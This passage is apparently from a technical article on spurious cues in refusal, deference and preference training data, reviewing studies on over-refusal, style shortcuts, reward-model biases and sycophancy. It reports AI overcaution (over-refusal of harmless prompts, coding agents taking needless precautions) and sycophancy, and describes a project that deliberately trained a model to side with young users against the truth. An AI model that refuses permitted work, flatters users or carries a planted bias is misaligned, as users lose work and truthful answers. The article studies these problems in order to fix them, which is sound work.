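Here η is the size of the step, and g is the gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that makes refusing that prompt more likely. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning to refuse x also makes the model more likely to refuse x′. The chance of refusing x′ stays the same if the gradients are at right angles.

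Lu and colleagues estimated a more general version of this similarity for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sounded harmful and 25 ordinary ones. They considered only the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses. The similarity between the harmful and the harmful-sounding prompts stayed high throughout refusal training, so refusals of both kinds rose together. For example, as the model learned to refuse a question about "terminating people I don't like", it also became more likely to refuse one about eliminating jobs at a company. Early in training, it even had around a 10% probability of refusing a question about hurricanes.

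The formula also suggests why closely matched pairs help. A comply example pushes the weights the other way. If the model is undecided about both halves of a pair, one step on each half changes its refusal of x′ by roughly:

η · g(x′) · [g(push-back half) − g(comply half)]

Alarming words that appear in both halves of a pair cancel out, along with everything else the halves share. This leaves only their difference, which in a good pair is the fact that decides whether the model should comply or push back. But if the model processes the two halves almost identically, that difference may be tiny, and the model then learns slowly.

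### Separating the prompts first

Lu and colleagues' remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), is to enlarge that difference before refusal training starts. In the first stage, the model processes 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another data set. Training pulls together the middle-layer hidden states of prompts in the same group and pushes the two groups apart, with the strongest push on the pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay unchanged. The second stage is ordinary SFT on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

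They prove that, under certain assumptions, the similarity of the hidden states sets an upper limit on the similarity of the gradients, apart from a small error. Pushing the states apart lowers this limit. This doesn't guarantee that gradient similarity will fall, but they measured it afterwards and found that it had fallen substantially.

The table compares DCR with ordinary refusal training, and with a version that simply added XSTest's harmless prompts to the SFT data. The first three result columns show compliance with harmless prompts, and the last shows how often the model responded safely to harmful ones. (I leave out the XSTest results because DCR trained on those prompts.)

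| Model | Training | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72% | 75% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Harmless prompts added | 69% | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DCR | 83% | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34% | 87% | 80% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless prompts added | 53% | 85% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DCR | 71% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
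| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 59% | 89% | 85% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmless prompts added | 59% | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | DCR | 85% | 92% | 90% | 91% |

DCR raised compliance on all of these tests and lowered safety by at most 2 points. But Llama 3's score on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%, and a grader model chose its general answers over those of the ordinarily trained model only 46% of the time.

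Adding the harmless prompts directly to SFT did little, which seems to conflict with the success of the 248 triggers. The results may differ because Xue and colleagues made each harmless example from a harmful one in the same training set, while the XSTest prompts had no counterparts among the harmful requests and made up only about 1% of the data.

DCR's first stage could also teach a shortcut, because its harmless and harmful prompts come from different data sets and the model could separate them by style instead of by harm. Two results count against this. The models still responded safely to harmful prompts from other sources, and the smallest model kept answering XSTest's harmless prompts while learning to refuse harmful ones from the same set.

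### "Patient", "irreversible" and "production"

Deference pairs have their own alarming vocabulary. A generator that has to write a case where the assistant should push back may well write about a hospital, a permanent deletion or a production system, meaning one that real customers use. If words such as "patient", "irreversible" and "production" appear mainly in push-back examples, the model can learn to push back whenever a prompt contains them. This is an inference from refusal training, since no study seems to have tested it directly by training a model on deference pairs and varying these words.

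*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that generators produce this kind of imbalance. The team used GPT-4o to write pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes messages. Their first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so they had GPT-4o invent the situations first and then write messages in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also told it to make the two messages in each pair as similar as possible. Even so, they report that a classifier that only counted words identified the label 88.9% of the time, though it isn't clear whether this was before or after they removed the most revealing examples. Telltale words included "crisis" and "emergency" for high-stakes messages, and "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" for low-stakes ones.

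Their labels describe the stakes, so some of those words are legitimate evidence. In the backup scenario, the label depends on the backup, so the same words would be a shortcut cue.

The worst case is a combination that never appears in the data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found such a gap in WildGuardMix, a training set for models that check whether prompts and responses are harmful. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful", so the set had no example of a harmful prompt with a refusal labeled "harmful". A set of deference pairs could easily have a similar gap. Suppose every production database in the data lacks a good backup and every test database has one. The rule "push back if it's production" then fits every example, and the cue-only accuracy is 100%. The missing cases are a production database with a verified backup, which the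 assistant should delete when asked, and a test database that holds the only copy of something valuable.

Varying the stakes words independently of the deciding fact would fill both gaps. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on a similar principle, with words such as "malware" and "firearm" appearing in both harmful and harmless prompts. Its source data include 155,769 harmless counterparts to harmful prompts.

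Stakes should still have some influence on an assistant. Deleting is worthwhile only if

p × L < B

where p is the chance that no usable backup exists, L is the cost of losing the data and B is the benefit of deleting it. Suppose the freed disk space is worth one hour of work. If losing a test database would cost 20 hours, the assistant can delete it when p is below 5%. If losing a production database would cost 2,000 hours, p has to be below 0.05%. The word "production" is therefore a good reason to check the backup more carefully. Once a check has brought p below both thresholds, it's no longer a reason to refuse. A developer can teach this by adding examples with an incomplete backup report, where the right response is to investigate further.

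Coding agents take precautions that the facts make unnecessary. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) contains 200 pairs of coding tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one fact, such as whether lost data could be regenerated. Across eight models, agents took a precaution in 11.2% (Sonnet 4.6) to 58.7% (Opus 5) of runs where that fact made it unnecessary. The benchmark doesn't vary words that suggest high stakes, so we can't tell from it whether vocabulary is the cause.

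It does show that agents respond unevenly to the deciding fact. The fact cut the rate of precautions by about two thirds when it was in the user's instructions, but by only 21% and 8% in the two kinds of task where it was usually somewhere in the code repository. The kinds of task differ in other ways too, but an agent also has to go and find a backup report, so it would have more room to rely on a word like "production" instead.

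A developer can check for this with the same kind of swap used for tone. It would be best to test the model in question instead of guessing which words matter. When Zhang and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they pushed each model toward refusal, the rankings agreed only moderately across models.

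## Length and the generator's style in preference data

Style can reveal the label in a set of deference pairs, but it is harder to detect than a single word such as "production", which a developer can search for and count on each side. Style is spread over sentence length, layout, hedging and many smaller habits. A generator told to write a case where the assistant should refuse may write a longer user message with more backstory and a longer, more apologetic reply. When different models write the preferred and rejected responses, each response also reflects the habits of the model that wrote it.

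### Cues in the prompt and cues in the response

A model can learn when to push back from a cue in the prompt. If users write three sentences in the push-back half of the data and one in the comply half, the model can decide by message length. It could also decide by phrasing if users ask "Could you delete...?" in one half and write "Delete..." in the other.

A cue in the response can't guide the decision in the same way, because the model decides before it writes the response. Under SFT, the model mostly learns from such a cue how to write its push-back. If every push-back target has four paragraphs and an apology, the model will use that format whenever it pushes back. The opening words are an exception, since a stock opening can make refusals more common, as Kim and Kim found.

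Under preference optimization, a model can learn a cue in the responses, such as length or style, instead of learning when to comply and when to push back. Suppose that declining to delete the database takes 80 words, because it needs a reason, and deleting it takes 20. In a balanced set, declining is the preferred response in half of the comparisons, so a preference for long responses is right only half the time. But if a strong model writes every preferred response and a weak model writes every rejected one, the preferred response has the strong model's style whether it declines or deletes. In the DPO formula from the first section, C is then +1 in every comparison, so the model can lower its loss by imitating that style without reading the backup report.

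In reinforcement learning, these cues can affect training through a reward model, which learns from preference data to score responses. If the reward model scores longer responses higher and push-backs tend to be longer, training will favor pushing back.

### When one model writes all the preferred responses

One cheap way to make preference data is to have a larger model write every preferred response and a smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. Nobody then has to judge the responses. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how much the style of the two models reveals. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Someone who sees only that feature can pick out the preferred response with this accuracy:

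accuracy = ½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

Here p₁ is the share of the larger model's responses that have the feature, and p₂ is the share for the smaller model. If the feature is a list and the shares are 80% and 30%, only the larger model's response has a list in 56% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7). In another 38%, both or neither have one, and a coin toss is right half the time. The cue alone therefore predicts the preference label with 75% accuracy, and more data from the same two models won't lower that.

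A cue can also exist when the overall difference is zero. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers about databases and 20% of its answers about email, the smaller model does the reverse, and the two subjects are equally common. Headings are then equally common in both models' answers overall, but within each subject their presence or absence predicts the preferred response 80% of the time, and a model can easily tell which subject it is reading about.

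Length was a minor factor in the UK experiment on tone, but it can be a strong cue in preference data. Curci and colleagues compared several pairs of generators with an existing data set in which many models wrote the responses and another model judged them.

| Preferred / rejected response written by | Preferred response longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 |
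| Qwen3 4B / 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B / 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B / 1B | 48% | 0 |

Length is almost useless for the OLMo pair, but formatting isn't. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold text and numbered lists. They tested it on an OLMo pair with little difference in length and on another pair chosen as an extreme case. The classifier scored 83% on one and 100% on the other. (The score is the chance that it ranks a random preferred response above a random rejected one, so 50% is guessing.)

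They then trained small models with DPO on the same prompts, changing only the responses. Models trained on responses from a single pair of generators were about 27 percentage points more accurate at telling preferred from rejected responses than models trained on the judged data, but they improved less on other tests. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

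| Trained model | Many generators and a judge | One pair of generators (average of five pairs) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.8 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Using nine generators helped three of the four models but never closed the gap. This may be because the researchers sorted the generators into three tiers by ability and always preferred the response from the higher tier. A model that could recognize the tiers would still get every label right, though it would have to learn nine styles instead of two.

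The evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic features and train again, which they considered impractical on such a varied data set. The judged data also differ in how the winner was chosen, so the judge may account for some of the improvement.

### Recognizing the author

Preference data labeled by people can still contain a shortcut if their choices correlate with which model wrote the response. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined EmoPrefer in *Style over Substance*. In this benchmark, people watch a video clip and choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven models wrote the descriptions in the newer version, and the two descriptions in a pair always came from different models. A classifier based only on which words a description used identified the model that wrote it 99.5% of the time, compared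 with 14.3% for guessing.

The researchers then tried to predict people's choices without using the text of the descriptions. One predictor received only the lengths of the two descriptions, and another received only their authors' names. The table compares both predictors with 7-billion-parameter models trained on the full task, using weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy.

| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Pairs of similar length (310) | Pairs where the usual loser won (552) |
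|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Author only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Trained model, text | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained model, text, video and audio | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

Knowing the author was nearly as useful as reading both descriptions and watching the video. Removing large differences in length barely changed this, so a developer who controls only for length could miss most of the problem.

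The last column works like a cue-swapped test because it covers the pairs in which people preferred the description from the author with the lower win rate. The trained models scored below chance on these pairs: they chose the description from the author with the higher win rate 63% to 80% of the time.

Some of that may be reasonable. An author can have a high win rate because its descriptions are better, and only one person labeled each pair, so some of the 552 surprising labels are probably mistakes. A model that had never trained on these labels also sided with the usual winner 64% of the time, so training on them can't account for the whole effect. In deference pairs, by contrast, the author's identity gives no information about whether a backup exists, so relying on it is always an error.

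### Low loss, poor safety

Refusal training is the closest tested case to deference pairs. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts, and varied which model wrote the responses. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the model being trained wrote every rejected one. In another, the model being trained wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.

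The training loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's responses, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high with the model's own. When given harmful requests after training, the models trained on GPT-4o's responses gave fully harmful answers 54% of the time on average, compared with 14% for those trained on their own responses. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the models' own almost perfectly, so the models probably learned to sound like GPT-4o rather than what to refuse.

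Another possible explanation is that some of the labels carried no information about safety, because nobody checked that GPT-4o's response was safer than the one it was paired with. In a third version of the data, the researchers pooled responses from 11 models and had the reward model choose the best and worst, which gave an average of 22%. Better selection therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, but mixing authors still did worse than using one author in all six models.

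Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the cue by hand, using a version of the data in which the preferred responses came from the original data set and the model wrote the rejected ones. The rate of harmful answers was 51% at first, 49% after they matched the average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched the responses' relevance to the prompt. Correcting the differences a developer can identify may leave many others.

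This result is consistent with Curci and colleagues' finding that more generators helped, since both fit the formula above. Style predicts the label when some models write mostly preferred responses and others write mostly rejected ones. Having one model write both kinds removes most of the difference in style between them, and so would having many models each write both kinds equally often.

None of these experiments uses deference pairs, and no experiment on deference pairs seems to have tested whether a model learns to recognize the generator. The formula still applies to such pairs, because it depends only on who wrote which responses. It is unknown how much the cue would harm decisions about deleting data.

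### What people's choices reward

Human preference data can reward giving way to the user even when no generator is involved in the labels. In an early and influential analysis, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from a data set that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

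P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ... + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. People also favored truthful responses. All else equal, no single feature made more than about a 6-point difference to the probability that a response was preferred, for example 56% instead of 50%. The effect is small in any one comparison, but training repeats it over thousands. A developer who mixes deference pairs with ordinary preference data may therefore be adding a mild reward for complying.

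Another of their tests shows how much the form of a push-back can matter. When users stated a misconception, the preference model used to train Claude 2 preferred a convincing sycophantic response to a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me") 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but it still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The bare correction was shorter, less informative and written by a person, so the test can't show which difference mattered most. In deference pairs, giving the push-back response a specific reason would avoid the differences in length and informativeness, but not the difference in who wrote it.

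### Testing one trait at a time

A regression can't fully separate traits that tend to occur together. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead changed length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness one at a time. For each trait, they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 responses to have more of it. Because these rewrites might also pick up GPT-4o's style, they had GPT-4o rewrite them again to remove the trait, then compared the two GPT-4o versions.

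Three people judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). On average, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the vagueness and jargon pairs. The commercial models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models were close to people on sycophancy.

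The four reward models had all trained on the same collection of preference data, so the researchers looked for a cause in a sample of 2,500 of its comparisons. Where only one of the two responses used a list, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a trait correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. The reward models may have exaggerated a slight imbalance in the data, especially for jargon. The researchers did not compare them with models trained on balanced data, so they may also have had some of these preferences before this training.

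To correct the reward models, the researchers retrained them with new comparisons added to the training data. They took pairs in which neither response had the trait, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preferred response as the winner. The table shows how often the reward models disagreed with people before and after retraining.

| Trait | Change in disagreement |
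|---|---|
| Vagueness | Down 22.8 points |
| Jargon | Down 17.1 points |
| Length | Down 3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Up 3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| List formatting | Up 4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general test of reward models. Disagreement increased for sycophancy and lists, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection, since the reward models already chose sycophantic responses less often than people did and lists about as often.

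The new comparisons are likely to cause overcorrection because the trait appears only in rejected responses, so the reward model learns to penalize it instead of ignoring it. Crossing would put the trait in the preferred response as often as in the rejected one. The new comparisons also contain an authorship cue, since GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response but not the preferred one. A developer who adds examples in which short compliance is preferred to long, apologetic push-back would risk both overcorrection and an authorship cue.

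### Labeling irrelevant differences as ties

Listing every irrelevant trait in advance is difficult, so Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), has a language model list the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

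These edits can also change the style of a response. A clearer answer is often longer because the explanation takes more words, so the reward model could learn to reward length. Deference pairs have the same problem. A refusal to delete a database has to include a reason, and a generator told to improve that reason will usually add a sentence.

Crome therefore adds a second kind of example. It takes the same two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is any use for the new question, so the clearer and longer one should not score higher. The loss for a tie is:

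tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. If the reward model gives extra points for length, it will give them here too, and training will reduce them even if no one has identified length as the problem.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds examples to the data. These are the accuracies for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly.

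| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training data set | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench (general) | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench (safety questions only) | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| reWordBench (reworded or altered text) | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

In the first row, Crome scores slightly worse than doing nothing on an ordinary test set but nearly 13 points better when the wording changes, so an ordinary test set isn't enough. The improvement was smaller in some other setups, and Crome did worse than RRM on a few categories of question.

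Removing the ties made the model less accurate on both RewardBench and reWordBench. However, a reward model could in principle learn to ignore length only when an answer doesn't fit the question, and still reward length when the answer fits. The researchers also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, which target style more directly. But a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and these ties led to worse results on RewardBench than the ties using unrelated questions.

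Developers could use ties with deference pairs too. Two refusals that give the same reason, one with an apology and one without, could count as a tie. Standard DPO has no label for ties, but including the comparison twice, once in each direction, has the same effect, because the tie loss is the average of two ordinary losses with opposite labels.

### Editing a response instead of writing a new one

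Another way to limit stylistic differences is to make the preferred response by editing the rejected one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo improved each answer while changing as little as possible. In a second data set, made for comparison, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch. The two answers in a pair shared an average of 43% of their distinct tokens when GPT-4-turbo edited the original, compared with 24% when it wrote a new answer.

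The researchers trained Llama on each data set and saved it after each of 18 passes through the data. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in its score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero is a variant of DPO that explicitly makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, while DPO only widens the gap between their likelihoods.

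| Training method | Edited answers preferred | New answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1.7 | −6.9 |
| APO-zero | +2.9 | −2.7 |
| SFT on preferred answers only | −0.9 | +0.5 |

GPT-4-turbo produced the preferred answers in both columns, so its greater ability can't explain the difference. Editing worked better than writing new answers under both methods that compare two answers. New answers worked better only under SFT, which never uses the rejected answer and so can't learn from the contrast. Even with edited answers, DPO lowered the average score on this version of the test, though it raised the average by 2.8 points on a later version.

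Editing also left some cues in place. GPT-4-turbo had edited every preferred answer and none of the rejected ones, and it was instructed to make the text clearer and more engaging. After DPO on the edited data, the model's responses were 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 characters longer after training on pairs of its own answers ranked by a judge.

A deference pair allows a stricter control, because the correct decision changes between the two halves. A developer can write two responses of similar length and layout:

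- "I checked the backup report. A tested copy is on separate storage, so I deleted the database."
- "I checked the backup report. The only copy is on the same volume, so I kept the database."

The complying response is preferred in the comply half and rejected in the push-back half, and the reverse is true of the response that pushes back. Every feature of the responses therefore appears equally often among preferred and rejected ones, whoever wrote them. By Curci and colleagues' formula, a guesser who sees only the responses is right half the time, so the model has to use the prompt to do better.

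The prompt may still contain cues, which the developer can limit by editing only the backup report and keeping the user's message word for word. Such close matching may not always be necessary. In one setting, covered in a later section, a control showed that training worked without pairing examples on the same item.

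## Randomizing the user's opinion, and planting a false cue on purpose

A developer can vary the user's opinion independently of the correct answer, just as with tone or style. Wei and colleagues did this in 2023 to make Flan-PaLM models less sycophantic, and several later projects have reused or adapted their method.

Their claims come from 17 public data sets for language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each item has a text and a correct label, which a program turns into a statement that is plainly true or false. For example, the review "this movie is great" becomes either the true claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment or the false claim that it does not.

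The program then inserts the claim into a fixed prompt. In one example, the user introduces himself as Daniel Acevedo, a 69-year-old professor at Stanford with a PhD in linguistics. He says he disagrees with the claim that the review is positive, then asks whether the assistant agrees. The options are "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree", and the target response is A because the claim is true. The program randomly picks the name, age, universities, order of the options, and whether the professor agrees with the claim.

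### Why a random opinion predicts nothing

The random choice gives four kinds of example, each about a quarter of the data.

| Claim | Professor | Target response | Professor is |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Agrees | Agree | Right |
| True | Disagrees | Agree | Wrong |
| False | Agrees | Disagree | Wrong |
| False | Disagrees | Disagree | Right |

A model that always repeats the professor's opinion gets half of these right, as does a model that always contradicts it, so the opinion's cue-only accuracy is 50%. Training on this mixture therefore discourages both sycophancy and over-correction, while training in which every user is wrong discourages only sycophancy.

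Random assignment only balances the data approximately. With 100,000 examples, the share in which the professor is right will almost always be within 0.3 percentage points of 50%, but with 200 examples it could easily be 7 points off. For a small set of deference pairs, it is therefore better to assign the cue in exactly equal numbers than to toss a coin for each example.

### Removing claims the model cannot judge

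Wei and colleagues argue that a model can't learn to put the truth ahead of the user's opinion if it can't already classify the claim correctly. Their example is the claim "foo + bar = baz". Whether the training target calls this true or false, the model learns only that it should sometimes agree with the user and sometimes not, for no apparent reason.

They therefore took 100,000 prompts, deleted the professor's introduction and opinion, and asked each model about the claim alone. If a model answered incorrectly, they dropped that example from its training set. Since the models didn't see the opinion at this stage, the filtering couldn't depend on whether the professor was right.

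The filter made a large difference to one 62-billion-parameter model. The model rejected false sums almost perfectly when the user endorsed them if it had been trained on the filtered data, but behaved erratically after training on the unfiltered data. A second model of the same size also did best with the filter. The researchers left the largest model, with 540 billion parameters, out of this comparison to save computing time.

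Asking once doesn't remove every claim the model can't judge. Suppose a model knows 60% of the claims and guesses the rest. It will answer 80% correctly, and a quarter of those correct answers will be lucky guesses. Asking twice and keeping only the claims the model gets right both times lowers the share of guesses to one in seven. The smallest Flan-PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, did little better than chance on the bare claims, so most of the examples that passed its filter were probably guesses.

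In the backup scenario, a developer could show the model each backup report without the user's message and ask whether a restorable copy exists. If the model misreads a report, the developer could simplify it or drop the pair. But dropping every difficult report would leave the model with no practice on the reports where it is most likely to fall back on tone.

### What the training changed

Wei and colleagues mixed five parts of the new data with one part ordinary instruction data and trained for 1,000 steps. Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

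After training, the models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, which have no correct answer. The three larger models also rejected false sums almost every time, whether or not the user endorsed them, although the new data contained no mathematics. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by −1.6 to +0.6 points, no more than after extra instruction training without the new data.

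Unexpectedly, the smallest model became less likely to repeat the user's opinions on the survey questions but began agreeing with every false sum.

"Disagree" was always the correct answer in the test on sums, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored 100%. This gap matters for deference pairs. The researchers considered adding correct sums, but they found in early trials that the models couldn't reliably recognize those even when no user gave an opinion. Noticing that 49 + 48 isn't two million is easier than checking that it's 97. So users who were right made up half of the training data but none of this test, and the survey questions have no right answer for a user to hold. The results show less sycophancy, but not whether the models learned to disagree only when the user was wrong. Later sections cover cases where SFT on correct targets failed to produce this selectivity.

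### A shortcut left in the claims

The professor's opinion doesn't predict the target, but the wording of the claim does. As Wei and colleagues describe their method, the program always uses the text's correct label, writing that the text "is" that label to make a true claim and "is not" that label to make a false one.

| Claim about "this movie is great" | Truth | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
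| It is positive sentiment | True | Yes |
| It is not positive sentiment | False | Yes |
| It is negative sentiment | False | No |
| It is not negative sentiment | True | No |

A model could therefore get every training example right without reading the review, by agreeing with "is" and disagreeing with "is not", so the cue-only accuracy is 100%.

The rule might explain why the smallest model agreed with all the false sums, with or without the filter. The sums contain no "is not", so a model following the rule would agree with them. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model was too small to tell true claims from false ones. Both explanations could be true, since a model that can't judge the claims has only their wording to go on.

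It might also explain part of why the filter helped the larger models. Before filtering, a model's own judgment of the claims matches the target only some of the time, while "is not" matches it every time. After filtering, both match every time. This is speculative, because the paper includes no test that separates the wording from the truth. Still, the larger models can't have relied on the wording alone, since they rejected the false sums.

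Varying the wording independently of the truth would mean adding the two missing kinds of claim. Deference pairs could easily have the same problem. If the reports in the push-back half say "no test restore" and "no separate copy", while those in the comply half contain only positive statements, a model can tell the halves apart by the word "no". A developer could fix this by writing some reports of good backups that contain negatives ("no errors in last night's copy to separate storage") and some reports of bad backups that don't ("backup completed to the same volume").

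### The same recipe on other models

Later researchers have used versions of the recipe as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) adapted it for SmolLM3-3B, training on 800 true-or-false questions, each with and without a user's opinion. On 100 new questions, adding an opinion changed the model's answer 24% of the time before training and 1% of the time afterwards. Accuracy rose by 22 points when the user gave an opinion and by 1 point when the user didn't. The recipe slightly outperformed the paper's own method, which doesn't require known correct answers, at about 1/85 of the training cost.

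They report accuracy as well as changed answers because a model that gives the same answer to every question would score perfectly on changed answers alone. This happened in two of their other training runs. Accuracy rose with the adapted recipe, so that recipe did not have this problem.

The new questions came from the same collection as the training questions and used the same format. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried the recipe on two of Google's Gemma 2 models and tested them on a wider range of formats. The table shows how often each model chose the sycophantic answer.

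| Test | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research survey | 91% | 49% | 99% | 99% |
| Philosophy survey | 90% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Politics quiz | 50% | 49% | 74% | 75% |
| Open-ended questions | 37% | 48% | 33% | 41% |

On the smaller model, the recipe worked best on the survey whose prompts look most like the training template, and it helped much less on the philosophy survey, which is laid out differently. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own results. The increase on the open-ended questions is weak evidence of harm because, judging from the percentages, it comes from only two or three of the 27 questions.

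The larger model's scores on the first three tests changed by no more than half a percentage point (the politics score rose from 74.2% to 74.6%). The training changed the model's scores on other tests, but didn't stop it from repeating users' opinions. O'Brien and colleagues were comparing the recipe with a method of their own, and may not have tuned the recipe as carefully. Even so, a developer can't assume that randomizing the opinion will work on every model.

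### What the template never varied

Some of this unevenness may come from the narrow template. Every user is a professor of linguistics, so the model never learns how to treat a student, or someone who doesn't mention a job. Every professor states an opinion in the same way ("I agree with the claim that..."), never tentatively or insistently, and never gives a reason. The opinion always comes before the question, the answer is always one of two options, and the conversation ends after one reply, so the model never has to defend an answer against an objection.

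The most serious gap for deference pairs is probably that users give no reasons for their opinions. Nothing a user writes in this data bears on whether the claim is true, so a model could fit the data by ignoring users completely, which would be a mistake when a user supplies evidence. The filter also removes the claims the model gets wrong, which are the ones where a well-informed user could help most in real conversations.

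The template also doesn't require taking any action or looking anything up, so its success rates may not carry over to the backup scenario, though the principle of crossing does.

### Training a model to side with the young

*Not all biases are equal*, a small course project published on the forum LessWrong in 2024, made the user's opinion decisive rather than useless, in a way that depended on who the user was.

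The project used GPT-4o mini and the same kind of true or false statements, again keeping only those the model could judge correctly. The prompts left out the professorship, which might have encouraged deference by itself, and gave the user's age, gender and location instead. In the age version, the target response always agreed with young users and disagreed with old ones, whether or not they were right. Two other versions did the same with gender and with the eastern and western hemispheres.

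The two main tests were an easy one and a hard one. In the easy test, users of both classes were right half the time, as in training, so a truthful model would agree with each class 50% of the time. In the hard test, young users were always wrong and old users were always right. This works like a cue-swapped test, because training rewarded siding with young users, and doing so here always gives the wrong answer.

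The table shows how often the model agreed with each class in the hard test.

| User | Truthful model | Model following the planted rule | GPT-4o mini before training | GPT-4o mini after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, always wrong | 0% | 100% | 56% | 93% |
| Old, always right | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the two classes were equally common in the test, the model's accuracy fell from 72% to 3.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model had been able to judge nearly all of these statements correctly, but now gave the opposite answer because of the user's age.

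### Why the model found the cue

Each prompt also gave the user's gender and location. In the version about age, these were random, so they predicted the target no better than chance. Truth predicted it no better, because young users were right only half the time. Only the combination of the user's age and opinion always predicted the target.

Neither the user's age nor the user's opinion predicts the target by itself. The target agrees with the user's opinion half the time, because half the users are old. The target is "Agree" for half of the young users and half of the old ones, because their opinions are random. A developer who checked age and opinion separately would measure a cue-only accuracy of 50% for each and conclude that the data were clean, although the two together give 100%. Headings can hide a cue in preference data in the same way. A safer check is to train a classifier that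 can learn combinations of cues on the whole prompt, with only the deciding fact removed.

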